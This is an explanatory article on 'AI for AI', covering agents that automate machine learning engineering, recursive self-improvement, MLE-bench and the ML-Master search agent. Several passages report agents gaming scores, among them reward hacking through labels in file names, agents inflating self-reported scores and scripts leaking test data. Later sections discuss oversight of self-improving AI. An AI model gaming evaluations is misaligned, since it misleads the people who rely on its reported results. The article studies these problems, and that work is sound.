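# AI for AI: using AI systems to automate and improve the development of AI

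## What AI for AI means and where the idea came from

AI for AI (often AI4AI) is the use of AI systems to automate and improve the design, training and deployment of AI systems. Most current work on it relies on agents, which are language models that write code, run it, read the result and try again. A simple example is an agent that takes a few thousand labelled photographs and writes a program to sort new ones. The proposed end point is a research operation in which AI systems choose the questions, run the experiments and build their successors.

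The definition follows Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Master*, a June 2025 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that did much to spread the term. They present their agent, which searches over machine learning programs, as a step toward AI4AI. The phrase is older than their paper. IBM introduced AutoAI, a service that prepares a customer's data and then picks and tunes a model, "with the aim of creating AI for AI", according to IBM's *Automate model building with AutoAI*. In the conference talk *Automation of AI*, IBM researcher Puri (2019) discussed using AI to build, deploy and manage AI. The computer scientist Holger Hoos had proposed much the same programme in 2018 under the name "automated artificial intelligence"; the abstract appears in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming.

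What changed between those proposals and the recent papers is the motive. Puri and Hoos both started from a shortage of experts and wanted businesses and ordinary users to have good AI systems without hiring any. Liu, Cai and colleagues start from the expectation that AI-driven development will become more efficient than development by people. Later papers use the term in that second spirit. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), for instance, applies it to a system that looks for better training data, architectures and learning algorithms. (The abbreviation has an unrelated life in farming: in the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence for Agriculture Innovation* (2021), "AI4AI" abbreviates the title.)

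### From data to a deployed model

A wildlife charity might want software that names bird species from field recordings. Its engineers gather data, in this case recordings that experts have labelled. They choose an architecture, which is an arrangement of layers that process the sound using many adjustable values called parameters. A training algorithm sets these parameters by comparing the model's guesses with the labels and adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce the error. The engineers then evaluate the model on recordings they kept out of training, make changes, evaluate it again, and eventually deploy it on volunteers' phones. This whole process of building a working model for a given task is called machine learning engineering.

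Developers of large language models go through the same steps at much greater expense. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a team at the Zhongguancun Academy in China developed the open model of the same name, which has 7.39 billion parameters. To choose the training data, the team tested mixtures of web text, code and mathematics on a model with only 0.3 billion parameters, because full-size trials would have cost too much. To choose the architecture, they compared several forms of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the pieces before it. They trained each candidate on 10 billion tokens (word fragments). They chose a design in which five layers use only nearby text for every one that uses all of it. Its error matched that of a design in which every layer uses all the text, and it ran faster than any other candidate.

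In the main training run, called pre-training, ZGCM-1 then learned to predict the next token over about 4.2 trillion tokens. It trained on a further 600 billion tokens that contained more reasoning and longer documents. Post-training taught it to follow instructions and solve problems, both by imitating good examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training algorithm favours those that score well. For evaluation, the team used 20 public benchmarks and an in-house set of 2,503 short probes, which takes only two or three minutes to run and so can be used after every small experiment.

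Somebody has to make each of these choices, test it and pay for the computing power, or compute, that the test uses. An AI system could in principle make any of them, but they differ in how much they affect the way a model learns. An agent can make training cheaper by rearranging how a computation runs on the hardware, or improve the model by cleaning its data, without changing the training algorithm. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) treats changes to that algorithm as the core of AI4AI and counts faster execution and better data separately.

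### Agents, harnesses and evaluators

A bare language model takes in text and returns text. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for a model inside a loop. The model observes the state of things (files, error messages, the output of a tool), chooses an action, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. The harness is everything around the model that makes this possible, including the standing instructions, the tools, the memory, the code that decides what runs when, and the stopping rules. Since a harness consists of ordinary text and code, an agent can open it and edit it. It can't edit its model's billions of parameters this way, which is why so many experiments in self-modification change the harness and leave the model alone.

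An evaluator is anything that gives a signal of a candidate's quality. It may be a test suite, a proof checker, a person, or a second language model acting as judge. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement because a system can only be "better" according to some evaluator. In the bird project, the final score is accuracy on recordings the agent has never had access to. While it works, the agent has to rely on a proxy metric, such as accuracy on training recordings it set aside. A high proxy score does not guarantee a high final score. For example, if the file names contain the species, an agent can read the labels from them and get a perfect proxy score with a model that hasn't learned to identify birds from the recordings. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend.

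### Stages and levels of autonomy

Liu, Cai and colleagues expect AI4AI to develop in three stages. In the first, AI assists people; in the second, AI leads with human help; and in the third, AI works alone from hypothesis to validated result. In mid-2025 they placed the field between the first and second stages. They compare this path to that of the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, where training began with human guidance and the programs went on to surpass people and improve by playing against themselves.

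The comparison with Go is somewhat optimistic, because the rules of Go score every finished game immediately and without error, and no such rule exists for a new training method or a choice of research direction. Ziming Liu writes in *AI4AI needs its own "world model"* that research agents can already produce papers of average quality, but researchers still struggle to tell what those papers are worth.

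Three stages are also rather coarse, since a laboratory may hand one kind of task over to AI completely and another hardly at all. The ZGCM Team rates each task separately on a five-level scale. The table lists the levels and illustrates them with the bird project.

| Level | Who does what | In the bird project |
|---|---|---|
| L1, basic assistance | People direct and carry out the work; AI helps with single steps | An engineer asks a chatbot for a script that trims silence from recordings |
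| L2, partial automation | AI runs a procedure that people specified; people handle the exceptions | An agent works through the engineer's list of twenty training settings |
| L3, conditional autonomy | AI adapts and manages routine work; people approve the consequential decisions | The agent chooses the next setting itself but asks before changing the architecture |
| L4, high autonomy | AI plans, executes and revises within objectives that people set | The agent gets the recordings and a target accuracy, and returns a finished model |
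| L5, full autonomy | AI also identifies the objectives and coordinates work across stages | An AI system decides that sound recognition needs a new kind of model, and sets about building one |

An L5 agent chooses its own objective. An L4 agent may work unsupervised for a week, but towards an objective that a person set. The team include L5 as a reference point, and their own tasks fell between L2 and L4. The levels measure only autonomy, so an agent can work at L4 and still do the job badly.

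### Where the idea came from

The mathematician I. J. Good stated the idea in its classic form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion". As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, this feedback can run through a whole research system of agents, people, automated evaluators and hardware, rather than a single program rewriting its own code, so long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff suggested that if better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, growth might be hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, credit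 him with being the first to raise this possibility for self-improving AI.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for changes, but only after finding a mathematical proof that the change will serve its goal better. This guarantee is strong but has been of little practical use, because the changes that matter in AI development rarely come with proofs. No one can prove in advance that a new mixture of training data will help, so people train a model on it and see whether it does.

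A more practical line of work developed within machine learning. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, aims at "the progressive automation of machine learning", as the organisers of a workshop at ICML (2021), a leading conference in the field, described it. Its best-known branch is neural architecture search. In *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, Le and Zoph (2017) explained that Google wanted it because a typical ten-layer network has around ten billion possible designs, and specialists were searching through them by hand, with much trial and error.

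Their method, summarised in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), uses a second neural network, the controller, to write the description of an architecture. The system trains a network built to that description and measures its accuracy on examples held back from training. Reinforcement learning then uses the accuracy as a reward to adjust the controller, making designs like the successful ones more likely. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the resulting networks rivalled those designed by people. The field then grew quickly. In *Neural Architecture Search*, White, Safari and colleagues (2023) count more than a thousand papers since 2020.

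In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune noted that computer vision systems first used hand-written rules, then combined hand-designed features with learning, and from about 2012 were learned entirely from data. Clune expected the same to happen to "the machinery of machine learning itself", and proposed working toward an AI-generating algorithm, one that learns everything needed to produce general AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, argued that many specialised services, still directed by people, could automate AI research, and that fast improvement of AI technology therefore did not require an agent trying to improve itself. Drexler's account is closer than Clune's to how agents entered AI laboratories.

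### What language models changed

Older AutoML systems chose from options that people had listed. IBM's AutoAI, for example, runs each algorithm from a large, human-written list on small portions of the training data, continues with the promising ones, tries transformations of the data, and tunes the settings of the best candidates. Zoph and Le's controller had more freedom, but people still fixed the surrounding pipeline and the kinds of parts it could combine.

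A language-model agent writes its own programs, so it can take steps that no one listed in advance. Given the bird recordings, it might notice that all those from one site contain the hum of a generator, write a filter to remove it, convert the sounds into images, and adapt a network that someone else had trained on photographs.

Breadth of search can't be the whole explanation, because AutoML-Zero, an earlier system from Google researchers, already had a very open search space. It assembled complete learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, as ScienceAlert's *Coders mutate AI systems to make them evolve faster than we can program them* describes. But it searched by mutation and selection, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of code and many research papers, so it tends to begin with something a competent engineer might try. Better proposals made open search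 spaces usable, but Liu, Cai and colleagues write that language-model agents still often explore too little of a space this large, and they built their own system to try to fix this.

### Tools, automation, self-correction and recursion

People use "self-improving AI" for several activities that have little in common, and the bird project can accommodate all of them.

An engineer who asks a chatbot for a data-loading script is using AI as a tool in AI research, but still reads the script, runs it and decides what to train next. Automating AI research means handing over those decisions too, so that an agent plans the experiments, trains the models and returns the best one. This improves the model being trained, but the agent itself does not change.

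During that job the agent's first program crashes. The agent reads the error message, repairs the program, tries shorter clips and gets a higher score. This is a system improving its own outputs, which is useful and now routine. But if the charity comes back next month with recordings of frogs, the agent starts from the same point as it did with the birds.

Recursive self-improvement is different. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines it as an AI system designing and creating a better AI system, "which in turn designs and creates an even better one". For the bird-song agent, this would mean revising its method of improving things, then using the revised method to make another, better revision.

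Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November 2026, give a notation that keeps these cases apart. They write one step of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\, \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $X^{(k)}$ is version $k$ of the target, the thing that changes. $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback, such as scores, error messages and human comments. $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The target can be a single output, the agent's model, its harness, the environment it works in, or the improver itself.

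In the chatbot and script examples, the target is the bird model and the improver is an engineer using a tool. In the automated project, the target is still the bird model, but the improver is the agent. When the agent repairs its crashed program, the target is that draft of the program.

Now suppose that after the bird project the agent writes a note in its memory to check field recordings for background hum. The target this time is the harness, and the change lasts, so the frog project goes faster. The agent may collect a thousand such notes and become very good at sound recognition, but still decide what to write down and keep in the same way as before. In the notation, $X$ has changed a lot but $\mathcal{I}$ has not. This is repeated improvement, which becomes recursive when $\mathcal{I}$ is also a target and the agent uses the new $\mathcal{I}$ to produce the next round of changes.

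*Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. At its second level, "self-evolution", a fixed updater changes the agent. At its third, recursive self-improvement, another procedure revises the updater. That procedure may be fixed or may revise itself, so a system can be recursive up to some point and fixed beyond it.

Which part of a system counts as the improver is partly a matter of judgement. Zoph and Le's controller got better at proposing networks during a search, so one could call it an improver that itself improved. But the image classifiers it found did not help build a better controller, and the rule that trained the controller never changed. The search therefore lacked the feedback that Good's argument depends on, in which the machines being designed become better designers.

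A series of increasingly strong agents does not settle the question either, because an improver that never changes can produce one. In AIDE², for example, an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner research agent, and the system accumulated a series of accepted rewrites while the outer agent stayed the same. A controlled comparison is more informative because it gives the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget to see which gets further. Liu, Feng and colleagues report that AIDE²'s developers ran this comparison, using one of the research agents it had discovered as the new improver. After three 50-step runs with each improver, the scores were about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was better.

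Usage in the literature is looser than this. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that software researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that improve an external artifact, such as a prompt or a set of tools, while the model stays frozen. Chen and colleagues are stricter than most. They call recursive self-improvement open-ended only when a system modifies the machinery or the criteria of improvement with no fixed outside standard, and nearly all of the 1,250 papers they collected fall short of this. Wu, Xu and colleagues take a middle position in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (2026). They say that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making the next ones, but that existing studies do not show that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

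Recursion is also separate from autonomy, though people often discuss them together. How much of the work AI does is a poor guide to whether each improvement helps produce the next. An agent at L4 can build bird models unattended for years without changing its own methods, while a laboratory full of people can be part of a recursive process if each generation of AI makes its researchers better at building the next.

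## The argument from machine learning engineering to self-improving AI

An agent that builds bird models for a charity does not improve itself by doing so. The researchers who develop such agents nevertheless often present them as a step toward AI that does. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe an "endgame" for AI4AI in which AI systems design other AI systems and refine their own strategies at the same time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontis-MA1*, post-trained a language model to do machine learning engineering and offered the work as a way to study recursive self-improvement. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, trained a similar model a few months later and call AI4AI a pathway toward recursive self-improvement. None of these papers sets out the whole argument in one place, but together they contain its steps:

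1. Developing AI is largely a cycle in which someone proposes a change, codes it, runs it and revises it in light of the result.
2. Machine learning engineering is a part of this cycle that a computer can score.
3. If a computer can score the work, an agent can search for better solutions, and its developers can train it on the scores.
4. The skill that the agent gains carries over to building stronger AI systems, including the agent itself.

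If all four steps hold, practice on ordinary engineering tasks can lead to AI that improves its own successors. The evidence for the third step is good, but there is much less for the fourth, which the conclusion depends on most.

### How much of AI development is trial and revision

Liu, Cai and colleagues base the first step on the way expert practitioners work, who try something, study the result, and use what they learned to choose the next attempt. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a similar process at a large laboratory. Ideas such as the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, find out what breaks, fix it and try again.

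The same report concedes that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at reaching them, and considers the objection that choosing what to work on matters most. Anthropic gives two replies. First, it estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, so people who do only that can each steer far more research than before. Second, "research taste" may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

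The first reply is convincing about speed, but it describes a laboratory where people still choose the problems. The second reply is a forecast. A decision that takes little time can still determine how useful the rest of the work is. For example, an agent could spend a month improving its accuracy on clean recordings of common birds when the charity needed to find one rare species in bad weather. Step 1 describes fairly well how much time each task takes, but it doesn't establish who decides which tasks to do.

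### What a computer can score

Most evidence for the second step comes from Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions. In *MLE-bench* (2024), Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI turned 75 past competitions into a test for agents. A competition suits automatic scoring because its organisers have already stated the problem, cleaned the data and chosen the metric. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research may not begin with a clear problem statement, and that finding the right data and metric is part of the job. *FML-bench* (2025) adds that the competitions emphasise managing data pipelines and formatting submissions, which may shift attention away from understanding machine learning.

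Preparing the scores takes some human judgement too. Du and colleagues used a team of agents to turn old competitions into training tasks, with automatic checks and repairs at each stage. People then reviewed the 160 remaining tasks and removed six because of unresolved problems with the labels or the scoring code.

Even a well-prepared score can mislead an agent that consults it often. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes the problem formally. An agent tries many models, checks each on the same validation set (examples kept out of training), and reports the best one, $\hat{h}$. What counts is the gap

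$$R(\hat{h}) - \hat{R}_{D_{\text{val}}}(\hat{h})$$

where $\hat{R}_{D_{\text{val}}}$ is the error on the validation set and $R$ is the error to expect on new data. After enough attempts, the agent may have found a model that happens to suit those particular examples and does worse on all others.

*AIRA2*, a paper from Meta (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), cites an earlier experiment in which researchers chose an agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score. The agent had already written the better entries, and choosing them raised the share of competitions in which it won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of the gap between the two methods came from agents gaming scores that they reported themselves, and some from using the same validation set to guide the search and pick the final entry. Bugs inflated other scores, and a lucky random split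 of the data could make a poor solution score well enough to be kept.

A separate program scores their own agent, AIRA2. It holds the labels and returns only a number. Every candidate is scored on the same split of the data, and the final choice uses examples that played no part in the search. With this setup, the agent's average position on the competition leaderboards rose with more time, from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorised data, had caused most of the decline that others saw in long searches. That is encouraging for step 2, because this kind of noise can be fixed. But the fix requires a stock of examples with known answers, which a competition has and a new research direction usually lacks.

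### Searching, training and the comparison with AlphaZero

Developers have used these scores in both ways described in step 3. ML-Master searches over programs with a fixed model, while Frontis-MA1 and MLExpert are models that learned from the results of running programs. Du and colleagues raised the medal rate of a 35-billion-parameter model from 37.9% to 72.7% on MLE-Bench Lite, a subset of 22 mostly easier competitions.

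After learning from examples, the model scored 62.1%. Two standard forms of reinforcement learning then lowered its score, one to 56.1% and the other to 60.6%, although a few points do not mean much with 22 competitions. An attempt at a competition involves many decisions and several experiments, so it is hard to tell from a single reward at the end which decisions helped. Du and colleagues reached 72.7% by rewarding each group of decisions according to the result of the next experiment.

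AlphaZero, to which Liu, Cai and colleagues compare the future of AI4AI, is the best precedent for learning from scores alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules of a game and no examples of human play. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the result, $v$. A search then uses the network to look ahead and arrives at better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules supply the true result $z$, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training changes the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

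$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The updated network plays the next games. In Go, the system took eight hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

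This method depends on $z$ being exact, but scores in machine learning vary by chance. An engineer who trains the same bird model twice with different random starting values will get two different scores, so a change that appears to help may only have been lucky.

Games are also quick to generate. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in about nine hours of training, or around 1,400 a second. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games, so each chip played the equivalent of about 23,000 a day. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent running one experiment at a time on the heavier MLE-bench tasks can evaluate only about 1 to 20 candidates a day. Their agent runs about eight times as many experiments by using eight processors in parallel, but that is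 still far fewer than the number of games each AlphaZero chip played. The models in these tasks are also small, whereas a single candidate in large language model development may need a training run over trillions of tokens.

Self-play also meant that nobody had to invent harder games for AlphaZero, because its opponent was always its own latest version and the difficulty rose as the program improved. Engineering agents have no such opponent, so someone has to build their tasks, and Yang and colleagues assembled 5,758 of them.

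The comparison with AlphaZero counts against the fourth step of the argument. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. The same training algorithm worked for all three games, but people wrote it, and nothing AlphaZero learned changed it. AlphaZero is evidence that a fixed improver with an exact score can produce superhuman skill at one task. The argument requires skill at one task to transfer to other tasks, and eventually to improving the improver.

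### What the next system inherits

*AI4AI-Bench* contains the bluntest objection to step 4. An entry to a Kaggle competition is a set of predictions for one fixed dataset. Agents tend to win by preparing the data cleverly and combining several models, while the learning algorithm remains a piece of library code that they never edit. When the competition ends, nothing in the entry passes to the next training run. If the bird agent wins a gold medal, the result is a list of species names, and the next AI system is no better for it. (The same paper holds that most compounding would have to come from better training algorithms.)

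Yang and colleagues reply that engineering is a testbed for studying self-improvement, not the loop itself. They say their system does not achieve general, autonomous recursive self-improvement. Their agent takes part in only a small portion of AI development, and the system that directs its search stays largely fixed. The agent also learns from the scores of finished programs, so it is better at optimising a solution than at judging which ideas deserve the effort.

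A stronger reply is that the agent produces a record of what it tried and what happened, as well as a competition entry, and developers can train the next model on that record. Genewein and colleagues count data among three ways recursive improvement can work, alongside better code and designs and the division of labour between many agents. On this view, the next system inherits skill, and the question is whether skill at competitions is useful for building AI.

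Du and colleagues tested this by asking MLExpert to improve the harness around GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, so that it would solve more problems from a mathematics competition for school students. MLExpert could change how the harness used the small model but not the model itself. On a final test with problems from other years, the small model solved 20.0% with its original harness and 43.7% with the one MLExpert wrote. Du and colleagues also gave the task to the model from which they had trained MLExpert, as it was before that training. With its harness, the small model solved 23.3%, slightly less than the 24.8% it solved when asked five times and scored on its most common answer. In another experiment, MLExpert improved components of algorithms in 12 research tasks. Its average score was 0.425, against 0.322 for the model before that training, and it did better on ten tasks, the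 same on one and worse on one.

So training on engineering tasks does carry over to some work on other AI systems, unlike AlphaZero's training, which didn't carry over from one game to another. It is less clear how much of this came from reinforcement learning, in which MLExpert practiced with scores. A version trained only to imitate examples reached 38.1% on the mathematics problems. Imitation accounted for 14.8 points of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added 5.6. The machine learning examples came from GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max, models from other developers. A laboratory with the strongest model has no better one to imitate, so it would have to rely on the smaller gain from reinforcement learning. MLExpert was also working on the harness of a different, weaker system, which doesn't show whether it could improve its own harness or training, and then do so again.

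### Other reasons to build and test these agents

Engineering agents may be worth having even if the fourth step is false. Yoon and Nam (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, present Google's engineering agent as a way to save labour. Building a good model takes many repeated experiments, and they hope that automating this work will make it easier for people and organisations to use machine learning. Their case does not rely on recursive self-improvement. They expect MLE-STAR to get better over time because it searches the web for suitable models and can use whatever other people publish. The agent's work still needed some checking, because its scripts sometimes prepared the test data using statistics from that same data, which reveals information about the test in advance. Yoon and Nam added a second agent to catch this.

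Chan and colleagues at OpenAI said they built MLE-bench to understand the risk that automated engineers would accelerate AI research. They warn that agents able to improve their own training code could advance the strongest models much faster than human researchers do. If that happened faster than people could understand the effects, developers might produce models capable of catastrophic harm before they had ways to secure and control them. They intended the benchmark to give early warning of this risk, and suggested it as a measure for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

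This use of the benchmark needs a weaker version of step 4. Competition skill has to rise along with the abilities that would accelerate AI research, but it does not have to cause the acceleration itself. In 2024 the best agent won medals in 16.9% of the 75 competitions. By October 2026, Du and colleagues had reported 77.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 22 in the Lite set. The two figures are not directly comparable because the sets differ, but agents have plainly become good at this work. It is much harder to tell from such a score how fast AI research is going, and Chan and colleagues themselves asked for further tests closer to the work of people who train large language models.

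### Five conditions

The four steps describe how agents might become good at building AI. For this to lead to self-improving AI that people could reasonably accept, five conditions would have to hold.

Coverage means that AI can do every stage of AI development, including choosing what to work on. *AI4AI Survey* (2026) finds that people still largely set the goals and decide what counts as progress. It also finds that systems strong at single components rarely manage the whole process reliably, which it calls the "composition gap". One missing stage can hold back all the others. At Anthropic, for example, human review became a bottleneck once AI was writing more of the code. To test for coverage, one could give an AI system a research budget and no list of problems, and give human researchers the same budget and the same agents to carry out their ideas. The condition fails if the researchers'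 choices keep leading to better results, or if people have to step in to keep the AI system's project going.

Reliable scoring means that automatic scores are good enough to replace human judgement about which changes to keep. To test this, the evaluator and experienced researchers who haven't seen its scores could each pick the best of several hundred proposed changes, and both selections could be tried at full scale. The condition fails if the researchers' selection does better. It also fails if the evaluator's picks get worse as agents search longer, because that would mean the agents are learning to raise their scores instead of improving the system.

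Liu, Feng and colleagues write that reliable recursive self-improvement needs both valid signals and the right component to change. Gains must reach the system that makes the next ones, a condition called inheritance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that changing one component does not necessarily improve a system's general ability to do research. The test for inheritance is to compare the old and new improvers on equal terms, as AIDE²'s developers did, and see whether the new one gets further.

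A system could pass that test once and then stop improving. Compounding requires gains to keep building on one another even as the easy improvements run out and compute remains limited. Researchers could test for this by running several generations with a fixed amount of compute for each, and measuring how much each generation improves on the last on problems that none of them trained on. If those improvements shrink toward zero, the gains are not compounding. The same is true if scores keep rising only with ever larger amounts of compute.

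Oversight concerns whether the path is acceptable, whereas coverage, reliable scoring, inheritance and compounding concern whether it is possible. Oversight means that people, or checks they have good reason to trust, catch errors before the next system inherits them. Anthropic warns that misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended, is rare in today's models but could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. A developer could test its oversight by planting known faults in an agent's work, such as a corrupted dataset or an evaluator that ignores certain failures, and counting how many reach the successor. The condition fails if serious faults get through, or if reviewers can catch them only by working more slowly than the agents produce changes.

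## ML-Master: searching over machine learning programs

ML-Master, which Liu, Cai and colleagues presented as a step toward AI4AI, is an agent that adds search to an unmodified language model. It keeps the programs the model has written, picks one worth another attempt, and shows the model the results of related attempts. In 2025 it won medals in 29.3% of the competitions in MLE-bench. Later agents have raised that figure to 76.0%, which is strong evidence that an agent with automatic scores can find better solutions by searching. But the language models inside these agents also improved a great deal over the same period, so the gain isn't due to search alone.

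### How MLE-bench awards medals

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They left out community competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly. They then screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. The tasks include predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade, deciphering ancient scrolls and, much like the charity's project, classifying bird recordings.

An agent gets a competition's description and data and has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. It must train a separate model to make them, because the rules forbid answering from its own knowledge or looking up solutions online. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret, so Chan and colleagues usually set aside a tenth of the public training data as a new test set. A grading program scores the file and works out where it would have ranked among the human teams. Medals follow Kaggle's thresholds, which depend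 on the number of teams.

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, an agent has to finish in the top 200 for bronze and the top 14 for gold. With 50 teams, 20th place is enough for bronze. The main score is the medal rate, the percentage of attempts that win any medal. A rate of 100% would be extraordinary for a person. Chan and colleagues found in October 2024 that only nine people had ever won medals in more than 75 Kaggle competitions.

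The difficulty tiers reflect how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. Chan and colleagues put 22 competitions in the Low tier (under two hours), 38 in Medium (two to ten hours) and 15 in High (more than ten hours). The Low tier is also the Lite set, which some papers use alone because it takes much less compute to run.

Medals are a coarse and sometimes misleading measure. In a competition to identify cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. *MLE-World* (2026), which trains a model to predict the results of machine learning experiments, notes that a score of 0.99996 there ranks at the 87.7th percentile and wins no medal. The same paper compares several agents on 17 tasks. On nine of these, no agent ever won a medal, so the medal rate could not measure progress on them. The older agent AIDE won gold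 twice as often as the newer Fusion, yet Fusion's average leaderboard position was 10.4 percentile points higher.

A few competitions also leak the answers. In one, the task is to predict which requests for free pizza succeeded, but a field in the data reveals the outcome. Chan and colleagues now say that this competition should be dropped, and they list three others with leaks. They have postponed the repairs to a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating existing scores. In the meantime, they mark entries whose developers report that the agent used leaked labels.

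The winning solutions are public, and language models may have learned from them, which is a harder problem to measure. Chan and colleagues tested for this with GPT-4o in 2024. The model did no better on competitions whose discussions seemed familiar to it, and rewriting the descriptions to hide their origin lowered its medal rate only from 8.5% to 8.4%. These results suggest that GPT-4o gained little from the public solutions, but they don't cover the much stronger models that came later.

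### A tree of programs

AIDE, from the company Weco AI, already arranged its programs in a tree. It wrote several drafts, then kept debugging and improving whichever looked best. This greedy search can settle on one approach too early. If the first decent bird classifier relies on hand-designed features of the sound, a greedy agent may spend the whole day refining them and never try the neural network that would have done better.

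ML-Master also builds a tree, but chooses where to work differently. Each node is a program, and each link is a change that turned one program into another. Liu, Cai and colleagues allow three kinds of change:

- **Draft** writes a first program that runs.
- **Debug** repairs a program that has errors.
- **Improve** changes the data preparation, the architecture or the training of a program that works.

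The condition of the chosen node settles which of these comes next. An empty node needs a draft, a broken program needs debugging, and a working one is ready for improvement. ML-Master then runs the new program and gives it a reward:

$$R(v) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if program } v \text{ has a defect} \\ r_q(v) + r_d(v) + r_s(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A working program can earn one point for each of the three parts. It earns the quality point, $r_q$, if its score beats the best so far in the whole search; the debugging point, $r_d$, if it fixes a fault its parent had; and the structural point, $r_s$, if it completes a round of improvement by meeting the stopping rule.

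The reward doesn't depend on the size of an improvement. A bird classifier earns one quality point whether it raises the best accuracy from 80% to 95% or from 95.0% to 95.1%. This makes the reward easy to reuse across competitions with very different metrics, but it discards information about which ideas helped most. The accuracy is also a proxy, because ML-Master measures it on validation data and not on the final test.

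### Choosing the next program

ML-Master adds each reward to the running total of the new program and every program above it in the tree. It then starts again from the top and moves down, at each step choosing the child with the highest value of

$$\text{UCT}(v) = \frac{Q_v}{N_v} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_v}}$$

Here $Q_v$ is the total reward of program $v$, $N_v$ is the number of times the search has visited it, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to its parent. The average reward, $Q_v/N_v$, favours programs that have led to good results. The square root is larger for programs with few visits, and the constant $C$ sets the weight of this term. UCT stands for "upper confidence bound for trees", and the method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs also use.

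Suppose that $C = \sqrt{2}$, a common textbook choice, and that the search has visited the parent five times. One of its children turns bird recordings into images, and has a total reward of 3 over four visits. The other works on the raw sound wave, and has a reward of 0 from its only visit. Their values are

$$\frac{3}{4} + \sqrt{2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln 5}{4}} \approx 1.65 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0}{1} + \sqrt{2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln 5}{1}} \approx 1.79$$

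ML-Master chooses the raw-sound program, although its total reward so far is zero. If the new version crashes, that program's total falls to −1 over two visits and its value to about 0.84. The image program's value rises slightly, to 1.70, and the search returns to it after only one failed experiment on the neglected idea.

The formula alone would eventually return the search to every program, however poor, because the square root keeps growing until a program is selected again. ML-Master therefore closes stalled branches. It abandons a program after more than three attempts have failed to beat the best of its ancestors by at least 0.1%, and a branch after more than 20 consecutive debugging steps.

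Training a model can take hours, so ML-Master runs three searches at once, each with its own worker. The workers first write the opening drafts together. Each then takes a promising draft and searches below it without waiting for the others. A worker that finishes its branch returns to the top and takes the best draft that no other worker is using.

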